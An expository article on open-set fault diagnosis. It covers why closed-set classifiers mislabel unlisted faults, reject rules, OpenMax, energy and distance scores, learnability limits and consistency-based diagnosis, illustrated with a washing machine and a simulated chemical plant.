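# Open-set fault diagnosis: how diagnosis methods cope with faults missing from their list of causes

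## Diagnosis from a fixed list, and the fault that is not on it

Fault diagnosis means finding out why a machine, an industrial plant or a computer system has stopped working as it should. Mechanics and operators have traditionally relied on sight, sound and experience, but software now does much of this work by inferring causes from sensor data. Khan, Nahar and colleagues (2024), in *FaultExplainer*, divide such software into model-based methods, which use physical equations and expert rules, and data-driven methods, which find patterns in recorded measurements.

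To build a data-driven diagnoser, engineers usually label recordings of faults they have seen and train a program to match new recordings to those labels. The set of labels is the program's cause list. A fault is known if it is on the list or in the training data, and unknown if it is in neither. Closed-set diagnosis always picks a cause from the list, so an unknown fault is given the name of a known one. Open-set diagnosis names the known faults and can also label a fault "unknown".

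### Detection, rejection and explanation

A washing machine stops in the middle of a cycle with the drum half full. Its control unit has started the pump, but the water level does not fall within a few minutes, so an error light comes on. This is fault detection, which means deciding that a system is not behaving normally, without saying why. The control unit needs only a description of normal draining, so detection works just as well for a fault that nobody has seen before.

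The repair manual lists three causes for a machine that will not drain: a clogged filter, a dead pump and a kinked hose. Suppose the actual cause is a plug of grease in the drainpipe inside the kitchen wall, which the manual omits because the pipe is not part of the machine. An owner who checks the three listed causes and concludes that none fits has made a rejection, the diagnosis "none of the known faults". The error light is not enough to reach this diagnosis, because it comes on for both a clogged filter and a blocked wall pipe. The owner also has to know what a clogged filter looks like well enough to rule it out.

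A plumber can go further and explain the fault. The pump runs, the filter is clean and the hose is straight, so something beyond the machine must be blocking the water. The plumber can trace the symptoms to this root cause, the original fault that produces them, without a list because he or she knows how the parts connect.

Software can have one of these abilities and lack the next. Khan and colleagues note that data-driven methods often label an unseen fault "unknown" without a meaningful explanation. Detection without explanation is just as common. In *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning*, Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026) trained a network on fault-free data from a simulated chemical plant, and it detected faults about as well as competing methods. They then compared the links it had learned between sensors with 22 pairs that the plant's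 piping and control loops connect. Across several settings, the network did not recover all the pairs it needed, so the learned links were of little use for finding where a fault had started.

Researchers use the term "fault diagnosis" loosely. *The LiU-ICE Benchmark* (Jung, Frisk and Krysander, 2024), which presents a test case built around a car engine, uses it to cover both detecting abnormal behaviour and finding its cause. Here, diagnosis means only finding the cause.

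### Why a closed-set classifier always finds a name

Most learned diagnosers are classifiers, programs that sort inputs into classes. In most of them, the network first gives every cause on the list a score, which can be any number and is higher for a better match. A final step called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Softmax raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. For scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of cause $i$ is $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.

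Suppose a diagnoser for the washing machine gives its three causes the scores 6, 1 and 0.

| Cause on the list | Score | *e* to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clogged filter | 6 | 403.4 | 99.1% |
| Dead pump | 1 | 2.7 | 0.7% |
| Kinked hose | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2% |

The grease in the wall could easily produce these same scores, since a pump labours against a blocked pipe much as it does against a clogged filter. The program would then name the filter with near certainty. The 99.1% is calculated correctly, but it is the probability of the filter given that the cause is one of the three, and that assumption is doubtful. Subtracting 100 from every score would leave the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the gaps between scores. The last step therefore discards any sign in the scores that all three causes fit badly.

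*Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025), a mathematical study of how such networks learn, traces the problem to this requirement that the class probabilities sum to one. Every input, however anomalous, must be assigned to some class, with no limit on how confident the assignment may be. Training makes this worse because it pushes the probability of the labelled class towards one whether the example is typical of that class or far from every class.

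Classifiers can easily be highly confident on unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed pure random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence in the digit it picked was 91%. They attribute this to the exponential, which grows so fast that a small change in a score changes the probabilities a lot. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks made of ReLU units, a standard component that passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero. They showed that these networks almost always give high-confidence answers far from the training data. Such a network computes a function made of straight pieces, so the gaps between scores typically grow in proportion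 to distance once you are far enough out in a given direction. In the washing machine example, doubling the scores to 12, 2 and 0 raises the filter's probability from 99.1% to 99.995%.

Diagnosis from a fixed list relies on what the textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the closed-set assumption, that the classes in the data are the only ones that exist. Training a model on cats and dogs, for example, implicitly assumes that the world contains nothing else. Adding an "other" class to the list does not fully solve the problem, because the set of unknown classes is unbounded and the training recordings cover only the strange cases that somebody thought to include. The alternative is to compute a separate rejection score and refuse to name a fault when the score is too high.

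Older diagnosis programs can have the same problem even without a softmax. A program that models how each fault behaves cannot diagnose a novel one, as *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) points out, but a model of correct behaviour alone is enough to detect it.

### Why the list is never complete

The closed-set assumption would matter little if a careful engineer could list every fault. Several things prevent this, and the first is that faults are rare. Jung and colleagues observe that collecting fault data by experiment is expensive and slow, and sometimes impossible. *Analysis and Applications of Deep Learning with Finite Samples* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a review of machine learning in nuclear power, describes the usual pattern in the records as long-tailed, with a few conditions making up most of the data and many others appearing a few times or not at all.

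New equipment has no fault history. Its owner can use records from an older unit, but Tang and colleagues warn that data from one machine may not represent another, and that data can look different even between two sensor positions on the same device.

A plant may also switch between products or production rates several times in its life, and the same fault leaves different traces in each mode. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (Li, Atoui and Li, 2025) shows one fault in a simulated plant splitting into two separate clusters, one for each of two operating modes. A known fault can therefore look unfamiliar in a new mode, and if its class is widened to cover several modes, an unknown fault may fall inside it. *Agentic4PDM* (2026) adds that the shortage of labelled fault examples does the most harm when conditions shift, which is when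 a diagnoser needs new ones.

A list of single faults also leaves out their combinations. Ten faults that can occur independently allow 1,024 different states of the machine, counting the healthy one. In *Compound Fault Diagnosis for Train Transmission Systems Using Deep Learning* (2025), the labels for four components of a subway train's transmission allow 131,072 combinations, but the dataset contains only 42 compound faults. No archive will hold examples of them all, and a closed-set classifier can't report a combination that is not among its classes. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025) removed all combined faults from the training data of a bearing classifier, which then labelled every combined fault in the test as a single fault or as healthy. Combinations are easier to handle than other unknown faults, though, because their parts are on the list.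 In the same experiment, a version with a separate yes-or-no output for each fault could report two faults at once without having seen them together. Separate outputs don't help with a fault that is not on the list at all, such as the grease in the wall.

### What a wrong name costs

An owner who trusts the 99.1% cleans a filter that was already clean, restarts the machine and may flood the kitchen, while one who reads "unknown" calls for help. Li and colleagues note that in industry, mistaking an unknown fault for a known state can lead to incorrect decisions, while flagging a known state as unknown gives field operators extra checking to do.

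The worst misdiagnosis of an unlisted fault may be "normal". Most lists include healthy operation, so a method can classify the fault as normal, and then nobody investigates. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) ranks this kind of error as the costliest in maintenance practice. The faults in that study were ordinary bearing faults that the classifier had trained on, but the consequence is the same for an unlisted fault.

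The asymmetry has limits, because an "unknown" may stop production while engineers search, and operators who get a hundred false "unknowns" a week will probably stop reading them. A useful method therefore has to keep both kinds of error low, and the right balance between them depends on the plant.

### The Tennessee Eastman process

Researchers cannot easily wait for unknown faults to happen, so much of the evidence comes from simulation, often of the same plant. In *A plant-wide industrial process control problem*, Downs and Vogel (1993) published a model of a chemical process as a challenge for control engineers and offered the code on request. The model, now known as the Tennessee Eastman process, has five main units: a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper. Gases react to form two liquid products, the condenser and separator draw off the liquid, the compressor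 returns unreacted gas to the reactor, and the stripper purifies the product. The model has 41 measured variables and 12 manipulated ones. Ammar Khodja and colleagues use 11 of the 12, which is why some papers count 52 variables and others 53.

The simulation has numbered faults, 15 of which have stated causes. Faults 1 to 7 are sudden steps, such as the loss of one feed or a jump in cooling-water temperature. Faults 8 to 12 are random fluctuations in the feeds and cooling water, fault 13 is a slow drift in the speed of the reactions, and faults 14 and 15 are sticking valves. Faults 16 to 20 have no disclosed cause. The dataset that Ammar Khodja and colleagues use has 500 simulated runs for each of the 20 faults. Each run lasts 48 hours, with a reading every three minutes, and the fault starts eight hours in.

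An experimenter can study unknown faults by leaving a fault class out of training, making it a withheld fault, and then seeing what the diagnoser does with it. The word "known" is ambiguous in such experiments. Li and colleagues train on faults 17 to 19 as known classes, although nobody has published what causes them. A classifier that correctly answers "fault 18" has therefore recognised a pattern without explaining the fault.

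Some of these faults are missed at the detection stage, before a method tries to identify the cause. Khan and colleagues ran a standard statistical detector on the 15 faults with stated causes, and it missed four, including a change in the temperature of one feed. A simulated plant is also an easier test than a real one, because its measurements contain only the noise and faults that its makers programmed.

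### Two measures: AUROC and the H-score

One of two measures that recur in the experiments is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which evaluates a method's "unknown" score. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unknown case scores higher than a randomly chosen known case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two unknown cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three known cases score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the 0.9 is higher than all three known scores and the 0.4 is higher than two of them. The unknown case therefore scores higher in five of the six pairs, an AUROC of about 0.83.

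AUROC compares cases only with one another, so a method can be badly overconfident and still score well. The digit classifier that was 91% confident about random noise was usually even more confident about real digits, and Hendrycks and Gimpel got an AUROC of 0.90 from its confidence alone. But confidence does not always separate known classes from unknown ones, even when a classifier is very accurate on the known ones. In *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026), an electronic nose sorted samples by the gases they gave off, and every classifier was at least 98.6% accurate on the known classes. On a withheld class, the network was almost as confident as on the classes it had learned, and the AUROC of its confidence was 0.567.

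AUROC does not account for how rare unknown faults are, so a method can score well even if most of the cases it flags as unknown are known ones. Suppose 10 of 1,010 cases are unknown faults, and a method flags 90% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the known cases. It then flags 9 unknown cases and 100 known ones, so only about one in twelve flagged cases is an unknown fault.

The H-score measures the quality of the final answers after a threshold is set. Zhu, Long and Yuan (2026), in *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization*, define it as the harmonic mean of accuracy on known faults ($A_k$) and accuracy in rejecting unknown ones ($A_u$): $H = 2 A_k A_u / (A_k + A_u)$. A method that gets 98% of known cases right and rejects 40% of unknown ones has an ordinary average of 69% but an H-score of 57%. A closed-set classifier, which rejects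 nothing, scores zero however accurate it is on the faults in its list. Li and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they tested six existing rejection methods on the Tennessee Eastman process. On average, each wrongly rejected under 2% of known cases but accepted more than half of the unknown ones.

A method could score perfectly on both numbers without working out the cause of any new fault. Testing that ability takes a judge who knows the true cause and can compare it with the proposed one.

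## Theory: how a classifier can refuse to choose a known fault

A classifier that can answer "unknown" needs a rejection score, which measures how poorly a case fits the known faults, and a threshold beyond which it rejects the case. The obvious choice is to base the score on the classifier's confidence. Statisticians worked out decades ago what a threshold on confidence can achieve, and their reasoning also shows why a classifier using one still labels some unknown faults as known.

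### Close calls and distant cases

C. K. Chow published the basic rule in 1957. Suppose a wrong diagnosis has a penalty of 1 and a refusal has a penalty of $c$, which is less than 1 because a refusal only sends somebody to look at the machine. If the most probable cause has probability $p$, naming it has an expected penalty of $1 - p$, so refusing is better whenever $p < 1 - c$. With a refusal penalty of 0.3, the program names a cause only if its probability is at least 70%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the program only needs to know which side of the threshold the probability falls on, not its exact value. With three possible causes, the most probable one always has a probability of at least one third, so the program never refuses if the refusal penalty is above two thirds.

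No rule has a lower average loss than Chow's rule if the probabilities are correct and the list of faults is complete. When an unknown fault occurs, the list is incomplete. The washing machine's clogged filter had a probability of 99.1%, so Chow's rule chooses it unless the loss for refusing is less than 0.009.

Suppose the owner measures only the current that the pump draws, and leaves the dead pump off the list of causes because it draws none. Clogged filters give readings around 1.0 ampere and kinked hoses around 1.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two faults are equally common. A reading of 1.2 is exactly halfway between them, so each cause has a probability of 50% and the program refuses to choose. A reading of 3.0 fits neither cause, since it is 20 standard deviations from the typical filter reading and 16 from the typical hose reading. But the hose is closer, so the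 odds in its favour are about $10^{31}$ to one, and Chow's rule names the hose.

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) calls the refusal at 1.2 amperes "ambiguity rejection", and uses "novelty rejection" for refusing a case because little or no training data resembled it. Consistent with this distinction, Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022), in *MetaMax*, treat the classical reject option as a closed-set method that only prevents confusion between known classes.

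In work on diagnosis, Dubuisson and Masson proposed in 1993 that a program should also refuse to classify a case that is far from every class, which they called distance rejection. The program estimates the density $f(x)$, meaning how often readings near $x$ occur when all the known classes are pooled, and refuses if $f(x)$ is below a threshold. In the pump example, the density is about 2 at 1.0 ampere and 0.54 at 1.2 amperes. A threshold of 0.05 rejects readings below about 0.73 or above about 1.67 amperes, including the reading of 3.0.

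Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier (1999), in *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition*, combined both kinds of refusal. They had recordings from only two converters, one fresh and one aged to the point where the car exceeds its emission limit, because ageing more on engine benches would have cost too much. Their program refused to choose if neither class reached a probability of 70%, or if the density fell below 0.02. Distance rejection alone treated a half-aged converter, which is still legal, the same as one far worse than the limit, so they marked one region between the two classes as "probably good" and another beyond the aged converter as "worse". This only works if engineers know roughly where the missing cases will fall, and the regions are hard to draw when there are many measurements. When the paper was written, they still needed road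 tests to measure the false-alarm rate.

Chemists reached a similar answer in the 1970s with SIMCA (soft independent modelling by class analogy), which fits a separate model to each class. Each model consists of the line or plane along which the examples of that class mostly vary and a limit on how far from it a member may lie, usually set at 95% or 99% confidence. A new case is assigned to every class whose limit it meets, so it may get one name, several or none. Since the classes do not have to share a total of 100%, a poor match with the hose does not make the filter more likely.

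*Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) extends Chow's cost argument to unknown faults by adding $P_0$, the probability that the case belongs to no known class. If a program names cause $i$, it errs with probability $1 - P_i$, because the case may belong to another known class or to none. If it rejects, it errs with probability $1 - P_0$. When all errors cost the same, it should therefore reject whenever $P_0 > P_i$. No training data exist from which to estimate $P_0$, so every method described below in effect uses a substitute for it.

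### Open-space risk

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues formally defined the problem in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). They worked on recognising objects in photographs, often with support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. Such a classifier labels everything on one side of the boundary "dog", for example, however far it is from any dog in the training data. They call the region far from all known data "open space" and argue that a program has no good basis for assigning a known label there.

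Let $f(x) = 1$ where the program names a given class and $f(x) = 0$ elsewhere. Let $O$ be the open space and $S_O$ a large ball that contains both $O$ and the training examples of the class. The open-space risk is

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}.$$

Open space risk is the share of the region labelled with a class that lies far from any known example. Suppose kinked hoses give readings from 1.2 to 1.6 amperes on a meter that goes from 0 to 5. If a program labels every reading above 1.2 "hose", the label covers 3.8 amperes, of which 3.4 are open space, so the risk is 89%. If distance rejection cuts the label off at 1.67, it covers 0.47 amperes, of which 0.07 is open space, and the risk falls to 15%.

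A program that never names a fault avoids open space but fails on every known fault. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as finding the $f$ that minimises $R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E(f)$, where $R_O$ is the open-space risk, $R_E$ is the error on the training data, and $\lambda_r$ sets how much that error counts. Their classifier, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second flat boundary behind the class, which turns the half-space into a slab. This removes much of the open space, though the slab still extends without limit between its two faces.

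The definition treats all open space alike, without assigning probabilities to different parts of it, because nobody knows where unknown faults will fall. It can therefore be used without data on unknown faults, but a low open-space risk does not guarantee that a method will catch them. A fault whose readings fall within the known region adds nothing to the risk and is still misdiagnosed.

### OpenMax step by step

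Bendale and Boult (2015) applied these ideas to neural networks in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*. They observed that only a small fraction of inputs from unknown classes get low softmax probabilities, so a confidence threshold rejects few of them. OpenMax, their replacement for the softmax step, works on a trained network and uses the scores it computes just before softmax, which were 6, 1 and 0 in the washing machine example.

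OpenMax first finds the centre of each class. For clogged filters, it averages the scores of all the clogged-filter training examples that the network classified correctly, which gives a typical pattern such as 11, 3 and −2. The full pattern matters because the scores of related classes tend to rise together. A picture of a hammerhead shark also raises the scores for other sharks and for whales, so an image that scores high for "hammerhead" alone is suspicious.

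OpenMax then measures how far each of those training examples lies from the centre and keeps only the largest distances, 20 per class in Bendale and Boult's experiments. It fits a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve with a few adjustable parameters, to these distances. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. Under broad conditions, these extremes follow one of a few types of curve, whatever the rest of the data looks like. The fitted curve $F_i(d)$ rises from 0 to 1 and estimates the probability that an example at distance $d$ is an outlier to class $i$.

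When a new case arrives, OpenMax ranks the classes by score and gives each of the top $\alpha$ classes a weight. For the class at rank $r$,

$$w = 1 - \frac{\alpha - r}{\alpha}\,F(d).$$

A case close to the centre keeps a weight near 1. Bendale and Boult used $\alpha = 10$, so the weight of the top class cannot fall below 0.1, and lower-ranked classes lose less. OpenMax multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the amounts removed, and uses the sum as the score of a new class, "unknown". It then applies softmax to the full list of scores, including the new one.

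Suppose the blocked wall pipe gives the scores 6, 1 and 0, far from the typical pattern for a clogged filter. If the filter's weight falls to 0.1 while the other two weights stay at 1, the filter's score drops from 6 to 0.6 and the remaining 5.4 goes to "unknown".

| Answer | Old score | Weight | New score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clogged filter | 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8% |
| Dead pump | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2% |
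| Kinked hose | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4% |
| Unknown | none | none | 5.4 | 97.6% |

The same scores that gave the filter 99.1% now give "unknown" 97.6%. If only the top weight changes, "unknown" overtakes the leading cause once that weight drops below one half. With $\alpha = 10$, this happens when $F(d)$ exceeds about 0.56. The method assumes that the top scores are positive, since multiplying a negative score by 0.1 would raise it.

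OpenMax also rejects a case if the winning probability is below a second threshold. Bendale and Boult kept this check because some unknown inputs lie fairly near a class centre but have low scores for every class. OpenMax thus combines the two older rules, using distance rejection to set the weights and then applying Chow's rule to the resulting probabilities.

Bendale and Boult prove that OpenMax limits open-space risk. $F(d)$ can only rise with distance, so the support for a known class can only fall as a case moves away from its centre, and earlier theorems show that a threshold on such a quantity bounds the region assigned to a class. However, the proof applies to the space of scores, not to the sensor readings. If clogged filters typically score 6.1, 0.9 and 0, the blocked pipe's scores lie very close to their centre, and OpenMax diagnoses a clogged filter. Bendale and Boult report failures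 of this kind, in which OpenMax did not reject unknown classes that were fine variants of known ones or looked very similar to them.

Lyu and colleagues note a further difficulty with rare faults: when data are scarce, the largest distances may misrepresent the class and spoil the Weibull fit. Their method, MetaMax, fits the curve to the scores of the non-matching classes, so each training example supplies several data points instead of one. With ten known causes, a fault with 15 recordings gives MetaMax 135 points and OpenMax 15, though the 135 still come from only 15 events. Bendale and Boult tuned their settings on a sample of images from unknown classes, but a plant engineer may have no comparable sample of unknown faults.

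### Other ways to measure unfamiliarity

OpenMax can only use information that reaches the final scores, and ordinary training discards much of the input's information before then. To tell a clogged filter from a kinked hose, a network may need only the pump current. A gurgle in the wall pipe doesn't help with that choice, so training doesn't push the network to keep it. To limit this loss, Yoshihashi, You and colleagues (2018), in *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition*, trained one network both to classify the input and to rebuild it from a compressed code. Rebuilding forces the code to retain details that don't help tell the known classes apart. They then measured the distance from each class centre using the scores and the code together.

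A simpler version uses the rebuilding error itself. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and rebuild it, learns to rebuild the kinds of recordings it has seen and usually does worse on others. SIMCA's distance from a line or plane is the simplest form of this error, since it is the part of a reading that the class model cannot rebuild. A large error shows that a recording is unusual, but it is evidence of an unknown fault only if the training data included the known faults as well as healthy operation.

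When a method judges a case by its distance from the training data, the choice of that data determines what a large distance means. *Generalized Out-of-distribution Fault Diagnosis (GOOFD) via Internal Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same method to detect faults and to reject unknown ones. It computes a case's Mahalanobis distance from the training data, which allows for how much each variable normally varies and how the variables move together. A large distance means a fault if the training set contains only healthy data, and an unknown fault if it also contains the known faults. However, the method fits a single centre and spread to all the known data, and one ellipse around several clusters also encloses the gaps between them, where an unknown fault may fall.

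A tighter arrangement comes from contrastive training, which moves examples of the same fault together and examples of different faults apart. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostics for Mechanical Systems with Unknown Fault Modes*, apply it to vibration recordings from bearings. The network turns each recording into a list of numbers $z$, and the training loss for recording $j$ is

$$L_j = -\frac{1}{|P(j)|} \sum_{p \in P(j)} \log \frac{e^{z_j \cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a \neq j} e^{z_j \cdot z_a/\tau}},$$

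where $P(j)$ is the set of other recordings with the same fault and the constant $\tau$ controls how sharply similarity counts. The fraction is a softmax over recordings instead of causes, and the loss is low when recording $j$ resembles the others of its own kind more than it resembles the rest. Song and colleagues then average each fault's recordings into a prototype. They compare a new case with the prototype of its most likely fault and answer "unknown" if the similarity is too low.

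Zhu and colleagues apply two tests to such distances. One rejects a case that lies more than three standard deviations from the nearest class. The other divides the distance to the nearest class by the distance to the second nearest and rejects the case if the ratio exceeds 0.3. Each test catches cases the other misses. A case 10 standard deviations from one class and 50 from the next passes the ratio test, at 0.2, but is far from every class. A case 2 standard deviations from one class and 3 from another passes the distance test, but the choice between the two classes is close. Neither test helps if training has placed the unknown fault inside a known cluster, and the contrastive loss does not account for faults outside the training set.

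Energy scores take the least work, because they need no new training. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, start from the total that softmax divides by and use its logarithm, the negative energy:

$$-E(x) = \log \sum_i e^{z_i},$$

where the $z_i$ are now the network's scores. A low value suggests an unfamiliar case. For the scores 6, 1 and 0 it is 6.01. Subtracting 100 from every score lowers it to −93.99, so the energy retains the overall level that softmax discards. In Liu and colleagues' example, a classifier of everyday photographs was almost equally confident about one of its own photographs (1.0) and a picture of a house number (0.99), while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

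The energy score does not fix overconfidence far from the data, however, because the negative energy grows with the network's scores. If a more distant case doubles the washing machine's scores to 12, 2 and 0, the negative energy rises from 6.01 to 12.00, and the case looks more familiar. Distance to training examples avoids this problem when it is computed on the raw readings, but methods usually compute it on the network's internal features.

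The remaining approach is to train the network on examples it should reject. In *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification*, Ge, Demyanov and colleagues (2017) trained an image generator on the known classes and used it to produce mixtures of them, such as a symbol partway between two digits. They kept the mixtures that an ordinary classifier got wrong and used them as examples of an extra "unknown" class. They assume that unknown classes share properties with the known ones, as an unfamiliar letter resembles other letters. For faults, this is plausible when two known faults occur together but doubtful when the cause is of a new kind. Mixing recordings of filters and hoses would not produce a recording of a blocked wall pipe. Liu and colleagues also tried real outliers, using a large collection of unrelated pictures to push the energies of known and unknown images apart,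 but few plants have a comparable archive of unusual faults.

### What can be proved about unknown faults

A threshold can be set to guarantee a limit on how often known faults are rejected. Suppose an engineer holds back 99 recordings of known faults, computes their rejection scores and sets the threshold at the fifth highest. A new known case is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. This holds whatever the shape of the data, as long as future known cases come from the same source as the 99. Wang and colleagues set their threshold similarly, at a fixed percentile of the training distances.

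The calculation does not predict how many unknown faults will exceed the threshold. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether any algorithm could also guarantee performance on unknown cases. Such an algorithm would train only on known classes, and as the data grow it would have to come close to the best available rule, whatever the unknown cases turn out to be. They proved that no algorithm can do this if every kind of unknown case is possible.

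The main obstacle is that known and unknown faults can produce the same readings. Suppose clogged filters and blocked wall pipes both produce a reading of 1.0 ampere. If blocked pipes are 1% of such cases, the best answer is "filter", and if they are 99%, the best answer is "unknown". The training data contain only clogged filters, so they would be identical either way, and neither more data on known faults nor better training can determine which answer is right. Only another measurement, such as the water level in the wall pipe, can distinguish the two causes.

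Fang and colleagues proved a second impossibility result that applies even when known and unknown data never overlap. It covers families of rules with limited flexibility, which generally include neural networks of a fixed size. The result holds because a finite sample leaves the edge of the known region uncertain. If an engineer has never recorded a reading of 1.5 amperes, that reading may come from a rare kind of kinked hose or only from an unlisted fault, and the recordings fit both possibilities. For fully connected networks, they show that detection is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Readings stored to a fixed precision are finite in number, but with 52 variables that number is extremely large.

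They also identify cases where a guarantee is possible. If the known data can come from only a finite number of distributions, detection is learnable exactly when one rule can be nearly the best for both the known data and every unknown distribution that might accompany them. They conclude that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, used a weaker definition of learnability, which lets the number of recordings needed depend on the particular problem. The stricter definition requires one number that works for all problems. Even under the weaker definition, it is not enough that known and unknown data do not overlap. It is enough if every unknown case lies more than some distance $\tau$ from the whole known region, or if known and unknown data do not overlap and the density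 of one of them varies smoothly. If the known region also has a limited size, the stricter guarantee holds as well.

Under the gap assumption, the right algorithm accepts every case within $\tau$ of some training example and rejects all others. It can never accept an unknown fault, since none lies that close, and it wrongly rejects fewer known cases as recordings accumulate. This is close to the distance rejection of the 1990s and to the nearest-neighbour scores that *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists among current methods, so the theory supports these methods wherever the gap exists. But the engineer has to choose $\tau$, because the training data contain no unknown faults from which to measure it. If $\tau$ is 0.3 amperes and a hose fault was recorded at 1.5, the program accepts anything up to 1.8. It would then label an unlisted fault at 1.7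 "hose", without warning that the assumption has failed.

### Why most rejections can be false

Even a method that separates known from unknown faults well may produce mostly false rejections, because unknown faults are rare. Song and colleagues report the share of unknown cases a method rejects when it wrongly rejects 5% of the known ones. Suppose that share is 95%, which would be a very good result, and that 2% of a plant's alarms come from unknown faults. Of 1,000 alarms, 20 come from unknown faults, and the method rejects 19 of them. It also rejects 49 of the 980 that come from known faults. Only 19 of its 68 rejections, or about 28%, are unknown faults.

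In general, if a share $\pi$ of cases is unknown, and the method rejects a share $t$ of the unknown cases and $f$ of the known ones, the share of rejections that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

If 10% of alarms were unknown faults, the same method would be right in 68% of its rejections. Its AUROC would be the same in both plants. For the plant with 2%, the surest improvement is to lower $f$. Wrongly rejecting 1% of known cases instead of 5% would raise the share of correct rejections from 28% to 66%, if the method still caught 95% of the unknown faults.

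The calculation also shows why detection should come first. If the method examined every recording, not just those that had triggered an alarm, and one in 10,000 came from an unknown fault, about one rejection in 530 would be correct. Almost all the others would come from healthy operation.

Repeated readings can help, and Boatas and colleagues recommended judging their converters from sequences because ageing is slow. If the plant with 2% unknown faults required two rejections in a row, and the errors were independent, the method would catch about 18 of the 20 unknown faults and wrongly reject only 2 or 3 known ones, so 88% of its rejections would be correct. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a known fault that looks strange after the plant switches to a new operating mode will probably look just as strange in the next reading.

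Whether 28% is good enough depends on costs. Of the 68 rejections, 19 are useful and 49 lead to needless investigations, so rejecting these cases is worthwhile only if overlooking an unknown fault costs more than about 2.6 times as much as a needless investigation. A chemical plant would easily meet that condition, but for a washing machine it depends on how much a plumber charges.

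## Theory: how a cause can be derived without a list of faults

Two papers from 1987 turned the plumber's way of finding an unlisted fault into a procedure. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) contrasts this method with diagnosis from experience, which relies on rules of thumb about which faults usually cause which symptoms. Diagnosis from first principles uses only the observations and a description of how the system's parts connect and how each behaves when healthy.

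### Conflicts and diagnoses

*Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) explains the procedure with a small circuit of three multipliers (M1, M2 and M3) and two adders (A1 and A2). An engineer feeds in five numbers and measures only the two final outputs.

| Part | Inputs | Healthy output | Measured output |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 3 and 2 | 6 | none |
| M2 | 2 and 3 | 6 | none |
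| M3 | 2 and 3 | 6 | none |
| A1 | outputs of M1 and M2 | 12 | 10 |
| A2 | outputs of M2 and M3 | 12 | 12 |

If A1, M1 and M2 all worked, the first output would be 12. It is 10, so at least one of the three is faulty. A conflict set is a group of parts that cannot all be working, given the observations, and {A1, M1, M2} is the first one.

The second conflict is less obvious, because the second output is correct. If A1 and M1 work, M1 delivers 6, so M2 must have delivered 4 for A1 to produce 10. If M3 and A2 work as well, the second output must be 4 + 6 = 10. It is actually 12, so {A1, A2, M1, M3} is also a conflict set.

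A diagnosis must include at least one part from every conflict set and no unnecessary parts. A1 and M1 each belong to both sets, so {A1} and {M1} are diagnoses. M2 appears only in the first set, so it must be paired with a part that appears only in the second, which gives {A2, M2} and {M2, M3}. In the last case, M2 could output 4 and M3 could output 8, so that their errors cancel in the second output.

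Reiter gives the general definition. Let $SD$ be the system description, $OBS$ the observations and $AB(c)$ the statement that part $c$ is abnormal. A diagnosis is a minimal set of parts $\Delta$ for which

$$SD \cup OBS \cup \{AB(c) : c \in \Delta\} \cup \{\neg AB(c) : c \notin \Delta\}$$

contains no contradiction. He proves that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal sets that share a part with every conflict set.

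Most of the narrowing comes from requiring diagnoses to be minimal. Five parts that are each healthy or faulty allow 32 combinations, and the two measurements rule out only five of them. Any combination that includes a faulty A1 remains possible, because a faulty adder may output anything. Assuming no more faults than the observations require reduces the remaining 27 combinations to four diagnoses. Probabilities narrow the choice further. If each part fails independently one time in a hundred, a fault in A1 alone is 99 times as likely as one in both A2 and M2. De Kleer and Williams therefore recommend measuring M1's output next, since no other measurement can separate the two single-fault diagnoses. A reading of 4 would indicate a fault in M1, and a reading of 6 would leave A1 as by far the most likely cause.

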